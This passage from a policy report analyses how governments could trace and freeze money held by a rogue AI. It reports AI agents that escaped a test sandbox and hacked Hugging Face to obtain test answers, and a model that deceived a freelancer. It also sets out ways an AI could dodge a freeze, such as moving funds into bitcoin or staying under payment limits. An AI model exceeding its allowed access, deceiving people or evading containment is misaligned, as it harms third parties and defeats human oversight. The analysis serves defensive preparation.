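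The second case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two of its models. The models worked as agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI had turned off some of their safeguards for the test. They reached the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they had worked out that it might have the answers to their test.

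Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses AI to help pick out important warnings. It then used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. The company had worked this out within days, but it did not know which model the system used. It had reported the attack to law enforcement.

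OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the company linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems on 19 July. The next day, staff found Hugging Face passwords and similar credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of the same credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

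The two companies therefore identified the AI nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. They later worked together on a more detailed account. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page report on the attack.

Nine days is fast for a cyberattack investigation but much too slow when money can move in seconds. Conditions were also unusually good, because the developer still had the agents on its own systems, had records of what they had done and wanted to cooperate. Even so, it had missed earlier signs. On 27 June its staff investigated an alert, linked it to the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop. The technical report acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

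The case also shows how much tracing depends on comparing records from different places. The server name in Hugging Face's records pointed towards OpenAI, but attackers often work through other people's computers, so the name alone would not have proved much. It became convincing when the credentials and the outside account matched as well. Like Hugging Face, a bank that had frozen a suspicious account would have a good record of what happened on its own systems but little idea where the instructions came from.

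### Showing that nobody authorised it

Identifying the AI doesn't rule out that a person directed it. A thief could run an AI and later claim that it acted on its own. If someone did direct it, ordinary sanctions and criminal law apply.

Enzer and colleagues, lawyers at Cahill Gordon & Reindel, expect that if an agent pays somebody under sanctions, American officials will look for the person responsible by asking who controlled the payment, who knew about it and who benefited. Control could mean funding the wallet, setting the agent's permissions, managing the system that signs payments, or being able to block a payment. Knowledge includes warnings that somebody could have seen, such as the results of a sanctions check.

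The lawyers designed these questions to find somebody to hold liable, but investigators could also use them to test whether an AI is rogue. Suppose an agent has sent $2 million from its employer's account to a new wallet. If the employer had raised the agent's spending limit the day before, and the money then went to the employer's brother, the AI probably has a principal. If the employer had forbidden such transfers and reported the loss within an hour, and the money was spent only on computing power, the AI is more likely to be rogue.

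It is difficult to be sure that no human instructed the AI. Even if investigators find no instructions, somebody may have given them over the phone. An AP2 mandate can show that a principal approved a purchase, but so many payments have no mandate that a missing one is little evidence that nobody approved.

Companies also have a reason to blame the AI. GovTech's *AI Agent's Unauthorized Hack Fuels Calls for Stronger Safeguards*, a Los Angeles Times report on the Hugging Face case, cites experts who warn that attributing too much to AI could help technology companies escape responsibility. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, argued that even the most sophisticated agent does nothing until a human gives it an objective. Blaming the AI might not protect a company under American sanctions law, since OFAC can impose civil penalties even if the company did not know about a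 payment or intend it.

Chowdhury's point shows that it is hard to decide what counts as authorisation. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but only within the test. In Marino and Juels's example, the operator never asked for a pyramid scheme but did tell the agent to make money however it saw fit. A principal can authorise an aim without authorising the means, and most cases in the near future will probably be like this.

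When deciding whether to freeze an AI's assets, a government may find it more useful to ask whether a principal can still stop the AI. OpenAI could stop its agents. It shut down the hacking tests on 20 July, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down all work that used the unreleased model mainly responsible or closely related models, although it found one more version six days later. A government would not have needed to freeze anything to stop these agents. If a developer tried to switch off an AI and failed, that would be some of the clearest evidence that no principal was in control.

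### Agent identifiers and "know your agent" checks

Money would be easier to trace to an AI agent if agents carried some form of identification. Payment companies call this idea "know your agent", after the know-your-customer checks that banks make. A bank or shop would check which agent was trying to pay, who it was acting for and what they had allowed it to do.

One approach is a public register. ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains, lets anyone record an agent's identity, its abilities and users' reviews of it. By August 2026 the registers contained 386,665 identities, according to Jin and colleagues, although many may never have done any business. BNB Smart Chain, which had 62% of the identities, had about one review for every 20 agents. An agent can also make payments from a different wallet than the one that owns its identity, so an investigator may have to trace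 both.

Allen and colleagues identify a more basic weakness, which is that a blockchain can preserve what somebody wrote about an agent but can't ensure that it is true. The same applies to the "Agent Cards" that agents use to describe themselves to each other under another standard. An agent also gets a bad reputation only after it has done some harm.

The payment industry is developing checks in which a known company vouches for the agent. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on how agents should prove that they act for a particular user. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair it. The alliance's payments group, which members from Mastercard and Visa chair, is turning AP2 and a similar system from Mastercard into common standards.

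By late 2026, banks and payment companies were testing such checks but had not adopted them widely. In August, PYMNTS's *Hong Kong Tests ‘Know Your Agent’ Controls in Payment Workflows* (2026) reported that Hong Kong was starting trials. In September, IT Finanzmagazin's *Know Your Agent* (2026) reported that Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International were developing a shared framework. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard had also released their own products for managing the risks of agents. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes November pilots by Visa, the payment firms BILL and Billtrust, and J.P. Morgan's Kinexys unit.

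These systems mainly help honest principals show that their agents are genuine. A shop can accept an order from a registered agent with more confidence, and a bank can see whose agent placed the order if something goes wrong. A rogue AI has no principal to vouch for it and no reason to register under its real identity. It would appear as an unidentified agent, somebody else's agent or an ordinary human customer.

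Identifiers could still help if the AI used to be a lawful agent. It might keep using its old credentials, which its former principal could cancel. The records would also show which accounts and sellers it had used before it escaped.

The checks would be more useful if nearly all lawful agents had identification. Investigators looking for a rogue AI could then set aside the registered agents, unless somebody had hijacked one, and concentrate on the remaining automated accounts. Banks could also refuse payments from unidentified software if they could recognise it as software. In 2026 a missing identifier was little evidence of a rogue AI, because most lawful agents and every human customer lacked one too.

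## Carrying out a freeze against a rogue AI

A bank that finds a suspicious AI agent among its customers can block the accounts the agent holds there, but only a government can order every other bank to do the same. In the United States the order would probably come from the president and the Treasury, in Britain from ministers, and in the EU from the Council. The published plans for responding to a loss of control over an AI concentrate on computers and hardly mention money.

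### Who would decide

RAND, an American research organisation, has rehearsed such a crisis in four two-hour exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior national security advisers. The scenario opens after a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the advisers learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems around the world.

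The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war, but they wanted China's help against a rogue AI, and they did not think they could prepare for both. They therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

A temporary hold on suspicious payments would fit that description, but Smith and colleagues do not list it among the players' ideas. The players thought of finance mainly as something to protect, and wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care.

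In one exercise, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised ordinary communications, so officials would need another way to reach companies and allies. A freeze would have the same problem. If the AI could convincingly impersonate the Treasury, it could tell banks to unfreeze its accounts, or to freeze those of the companies trying to stop it. Banks would need a way to check an order without email or the phone, such as a code that officials had delivered by hand.

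### What the published plans cover

Several groups have written about detecting a loss of control, deciding how serious it is and containing the AI. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes seven warning signs. One is "unauthorized resource acquisition", which includes getting into restricted networks and manipulating people into helping. The paper suggests watching for unexpected network connections and unusual requests for permissions. Unexplained payments would be a natural addition, but somebody would have to ask the banks to look for them.

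The same paper sets out a scale of warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a breakdown of control that corrective measures cannot repair. The level rises as incidents spread from laboratories to ordinary use and as several signs appear together. The paper leaves specific responses to later papers, so a government could conclude that the warning level was 4 and still not know what to do.

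In another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. That is a good reason to watch an AI's money, but the recommendations in their summary concern monitoring, computing power, security and coordination, and none mentions finance.

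*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes containing an AI by cutting it off from the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity it needs to keep running. The measures come in three classes. Class 0 disrupts no more than a single data centre. Class 1 can shut down whole cloud regions or parts of the internet. Class 2 switches off power and factories, which could harm billions of people, so the paper would reserve it for when humanity is about to lose control altogether.

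Money is not on the list, although Gruetzemacher expects that a powerful rogue AI may control "monetary or physical assets". An AI running on stolen computers could do without money, which may be why the framework leaves it out. But a freeze would fill a gap between Class 0 and Class 1, because it could affect an AI in many data centres at once while leaving the internet and electricity on.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, come closest to proposing a financial measure. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. To stop a rogue AI from spreading and gathering resources, they suggest that cloud companies, online financial services and websites where people hire freelancers strictly check customers' identities or require proof that they are human. They also suggest publicity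 campaigns to discourage people from cooperating with the AI. The checks would make it harder for an AI to open an account but would not take away money it already had.

Other proposals also focus on the AI itself. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) covers where a company uses an AI system, what the system can affect and what the company permits it to do. A company could apply this to money by giving its agent a low spending limit, but the limit would help only while the agent used the company's account. In Britain, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*, a think tank called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants the government to have emergency powers to direct AI companies and restrict access to their models. TechRound reports that the MP Alex Sobel proposed letting a minister turn off data centres and AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk. A minister with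 these powers would still need sanctions law or a court to freeze the AI's money.

### Preparing without a named target

Before the invasion of Ukraine, allied officials had about three months to prepare sanctions, and they knew whom they might have to act against. Officials preparing for a rogue AI would not know its accounts, its custodians or how much money it had.

Officials could do much of the work without knowing these things. They could draft orders with a blank for the account numbers, keep a list of contacts at banks, stablecoin issuers and cloud companies, and agree with other governments on how to act at the same moment. They could also hold a drill with a fictional AI and measure how many hours pass before every bank has blocked the AI's accounts.

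It would be harder to agree on when to act. Suppose a developer reports that a copy of its model has escaped. Banks could start a quiet search at once, because it would do little harm to customers. They could block particular accounts once investigators had traced money to those accounts. A government might stop all large payments only if the AI was emptying accounts at many banks. Gruetzemacher's rule is that the damage from the incident should roughly match the damage the measure would do.

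Gruetzemacher also distinguishes between measures that officials escalate step by step and circuit breakers, which work automatically and reset quickly. American stock markets have circuit breakers that stop trading when prices fall very fast. A similar rule for payments might delay by a day any transfer above $100,000 from a new account to a cloud company. It would act faster than a minister, but an AI that knew the limit could avoid the delay by sending $99,000. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers mainly for accidents, because an adversary can adapt to them.

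Officials would have to be just as careful about ending the freeze. Gruetzemacher warns that if they relax containment while the threat remains, they are back where they started. A hidden copy of the AI could wait for news that restrictions were ending. It would therefore be safer to release accounts one at a time, as their owners proved who they were, than to release them all on an announced date.

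### Freezing first and checking afterwards

If investigators could not tell which accounts belonged to the AI, a government could freeze a large number and release each one after checking that it was not the AI's. This would be faster than identifying the AI's accounts first, but it would also freeze other people's accounts by mistake. Governments have imposed broad freezes before, though for other reasons.

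The broadest was in the United States, where President Franklin Roosevelt suspended all banking transactions with immediate effect at 1 a.m. on Monday 6 March 1933 (Jabaily, *Bank Holiday of 1933*). He had taken office 36 hours earlier and wanted to stop a wave of bank failures. The four-day order covered the country's 21,000 banks (Martorelli 2023, *The 1933 Bank Holiday*).

On the Thursday, Roosevelt extended the closure. He explained his plan on the radio on Sunday evening, and the first banks reopened the next day under licences that the Treasury gave only to banks it considered sound. The New York Fed reports that depositors queued to bring back their cash and within two weeks had returned more than half of what they had hoarded.

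Roosevelt could close the banks overnight because he did not have to identify anyone. Nearly all the customers he cut off had done nothing wrong, but many of them had cash at home, and the closure was meant to protect their savings. People who pay for everything by card or phone would find a week without banks much harder. The Treasury had to check only thousands of banks before it could restore service, whereas after a freeze aimed at an AI, someone would have to check the customers, who are far more numerous.

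Canada used a much narrower freeze in February 2022 against people taking part in illegal road blockades. The government made the order on 15 February, according to the Parliament of Canada. The RCMP's *Enforcement under the Emergencies Act* (2022) explains that the national police gave banks information about people and companies, and that the banks had to decide which accounts to freeze.

By 21 February, banks had frozen about 280 accounts, credit cards and lines of credit containing about C$7.9 million, according to a government answer on openparliament.ca. Almost half the money, C$3.8 million, came from a payment processor. Banks began releasing accounts the same day and finished by 24 February, according to testimony to the Parliament of Canada (2022). No freeze under the order therefore lasted more than nine days, though some accounts may have stayed frozen longer under separate court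 orders.

Angelina Mason of the Canadian Bankers Association told a parliamentary committee that nobody had used the power before and that there was "some real-time learning" as banks applied it, according to openparliament.ca. She said it helped to know from the start that the order did not apply to anything people had done before its date. But the order set no minimum sum, according to a finance official's testimony on the same site, so even an account with very little in it could be frozen.

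The Canadian freeze ended quickly partly because the police had names and could tell the banks when somebody had left the protest. There were also only 280 accounts and cards, so bank employees could look at each one. If nobody knew which accounts an AI was using, a search for them could produce a far longer list.

### How many innocent customers a wide freeze would catch

Suppose banks in several countries have 1 billion accounts in total, and a rogue AI controls 10,000 of them. The banks have a test that flags 99% of the AI's accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other accounts. These numbers are invented, and a real test would probably do worse.

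The test would flag 9,900 of the AI's accounts, but it would also flag 0.1% of the 999,990,000 innocent accounts, or about 1 million. Only about one flagged account in 100 would belong to the AI, because there are so many more innocent accounts.

In general, if *p* is the share of all accounts that the AI runs, *s* is the share of those that the test catches and *f* is the share of innocent accounts that it wrongly flags, then:

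share of flagged accounts that belong to the AI = (*p* × *s*) ÷ (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

In the example, *p* is 0.00001. The table shows how the result changes with the rate of false alarms.

| Innocent accounts wrongly flagged | False alarms | AI accounts found | Share of flagged accounts that belong to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 1,000,000 | 9,900 | 1% |
| 0.01% | About 100,000 | 9,900 | 9% |
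| 0.001% | About 10,000 | 9,900 | 50% |

For about half of the accounts it flags to be the rogue AI's, the test could wrongly flag at most one in every 100,000 innocent accounts. That would be hard to achieve because lawful AI agents and a rogue AI can make very similar payments.

Checking a million customers at 20 minutes each would also take about 337,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 8,400 people. The banks could manage this between them, but some customers would wait all week for their money. The check would also have to be hard for an AI to pass. A video call might not be enough, and the AI could pay someone to go to a branch with real documents.

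Banks could make fewer mistakes by adding a second test. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 9,800 of the AI's accounts and only 1,000 innocent ones would fail both. But tests tend to be wrong about the same accounts. Two tests that both looked for automated behaviour, for example, would flag many of the same lawful agents.

Banks would probably do better to search fewer accounts. An AI that rents computing power has to pay for it, so banks could start with accounts that had recently paid a cloud company. Suppose there were 5 million of these accounts and the AI ran 8,000 of them. The original test would flag about 7,900 of the AI's accounts and 5,000 innocent ones. Banks would miss the AI's 2,000 accounts outside the search, but most of the accounts they froze would be ones the AI ran.

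Whether a million mistaken freezes would be too many depends on how dangerous the AI is. If each wrongly frozen customer lost $200, the total cost would be $200 million. That would not be worth paying to stop an AI that only stole money and held about that much, but it might be worth paying to stop an attack on a country's power supply.

### How much of the money a freeze would catch

A freeze needs attribution, obedient custodians and good timing, and a weakness in any of them reduces what it catches. A simple formula combines them:

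share frozen = the sum, over all types of asset, of (weight × attributed × obedient × still there)

The weight is the share of the target's fortune held in that type of asset. "Attributed" is the share of those holdings that investigators have linked to the target. "Obedient" is the share of the attributed holdings kept by custodians who follow the order. "Still there" is the share of that portion that has not moved when the order takes effect. Because the last three shares are multiplied together, a freeze can miss most of the holdings even when each share is fairly high. If each is 70%, the freeze catches only 34%.

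Suppose an AI has $1 billion, with $400 million in bank accounts, $400 million in stablecoins and $200 million in bitcoin for which it holds the keys. Investigators have traced half of each. The table compares this case with Russia's reserves. The figures for the AI are all assumptions, and those for Russia are rough.

| Owner and asset | Weight | Attributed | Obedient | Still there | Share of the whole fortune frozen |
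|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI: bank accounts | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 10.8% |
| AI: stablecoins | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8.0% |
| AI: bitcoin | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Russia: foreign currency except renminbi | 0.61 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 49% |
| Russia: renminbi | 0.17 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Russia: gold | 0.22 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The freeze would catch $108 million in bank accounts, $80 million in stablecoins and $5 million in bitcoin, for a total of $193 million, or about 19% of the AI's money. The bitcoin figure is so low because the example assumes that only 5% of the traced coins are with a company that can block them.

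The Russian figures illustrate the formula but do not test it. The 0.8 for obedient custodians is the $300 billion that Russia said it had lost divided by its $375 billion in these currencies. The table also assumes that Russia moved nothing during the weekend before the orders, because nobody has published a figure for how much it moved.

In the AI example, better attribution could increase the sum frozen the most. If investigators traced everything, the sum would double to $386 million. If they still traced only half but nothing moved before the freeze order, it would be $345 million. If every bank and stablecoin issuer obeyed but nothing else changed, it would be $225 million. Different assumptions could change this ranking, especially if the AI used banks in countries that ignored the freeze.

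The conditions also affect each other. Investigators who wait can trace more money, but the AI has longer to move it. Suppose that after another week they had traced 80% of each asset, but only 30% of the bank money and 20% of the stablecoins were still in place. The freeze would then catch about $146 million, $47 million less than if they had acted earlier with weaker evidence. Waiting would make sense only if the AI had not noticed the investigators and was leaving its money in place.

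### Whether the AI would see the freeze coming

An AI that could gather $1 billion would probably know that governments freeze assets. Gruetzemacher expects a powerful and well-established rogue AI to anticipate and prepare for containment measures.

A rogue AI would not need a very clever plan to avoid most of a freeze. If the AI in the example moved everything into bitcoin before the freeze, and the other assumptions about bitcoin stayed the same, the freeze would catch 2.5% of its money, or $25 million. The AI could also spend the money early on computing power, hire helpers in advance or keep accounts in countries that would not cooperate. On this view, a freeze would catch only careless AIs, which people might be able to stop in other ways.

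This is a serious objection, and it probably rules out a freeze as the only defence against a very capable AI. But these precautions cost the AI money. Suppose it keeps its money in bitcoin and has to pay people 15% to turn it into ordinary money that cloud companies will accept. Its $1 billion would then buy only $850 million of computing. Without anyone blocking an account, the threat of a freeze would have cost it $150 million, not much less than the $193 million in the original example.

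The people who exchange the money are also a risk to the AI, especially if it has deceived them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a test from before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, in which the model got a freelancer to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots by claiming to have a vision impairment. A helper who learned the truth might go to the police, which is a good reason to combine a freeze with a publicity campaign like the one Barnett and colleagues suggest. Each blocked account would also force the AI to find another helper or use a reserve account, and investigators could watch for both.

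The effect of a partial freeze depends on how fast the AI spends money. If it spent $20 million a day on computing, its $1 billion would last 50 days. With $193 million frozen, the rest would last about 40. An AI that needed only $1 million a day would still have enough for more than two years, so the same freeze would hardly affect it. Cloud companies would do more to stop such an AI by checking who their customers are and switching off the machines it rents.

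The objection also assumes that the AI has had time to prepare. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable AI escapes in which it still depends on computers that people can identify and has not yet set up backups. It might have only a few accounts and no trusted helpers. A freeze at that point might catch only a few thousand dollars, but this could be all the AI had for renting its next machines. Gruetzemacher also describes swarms of simpler agents that copy themselves between computers. They might not foresee a freeze, but their money could be in so many small accounts that banks would have trouble finding it without blocking many innocent customers.

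Gruetzemacher argues that good preparation could deter an AI from trying to take control by making it less sure of succeeding. The threat has to be believable, however. A freeze is more believable than a blackout because governments freeze assets regularly and have never deliberately switched off a country's electricity to stop an AI. But an AI that had already escaped might respond to a freeze by immediately spending whatever it had left or launching an attack it had been delaying. Gruetzemacher makes a similar point about systems that know they will soon be replaced, which may take large risks because they have little time left. Officials who knew where some of the AI's machines were would therefore do better to shut them down at the same moment as they froze the money.
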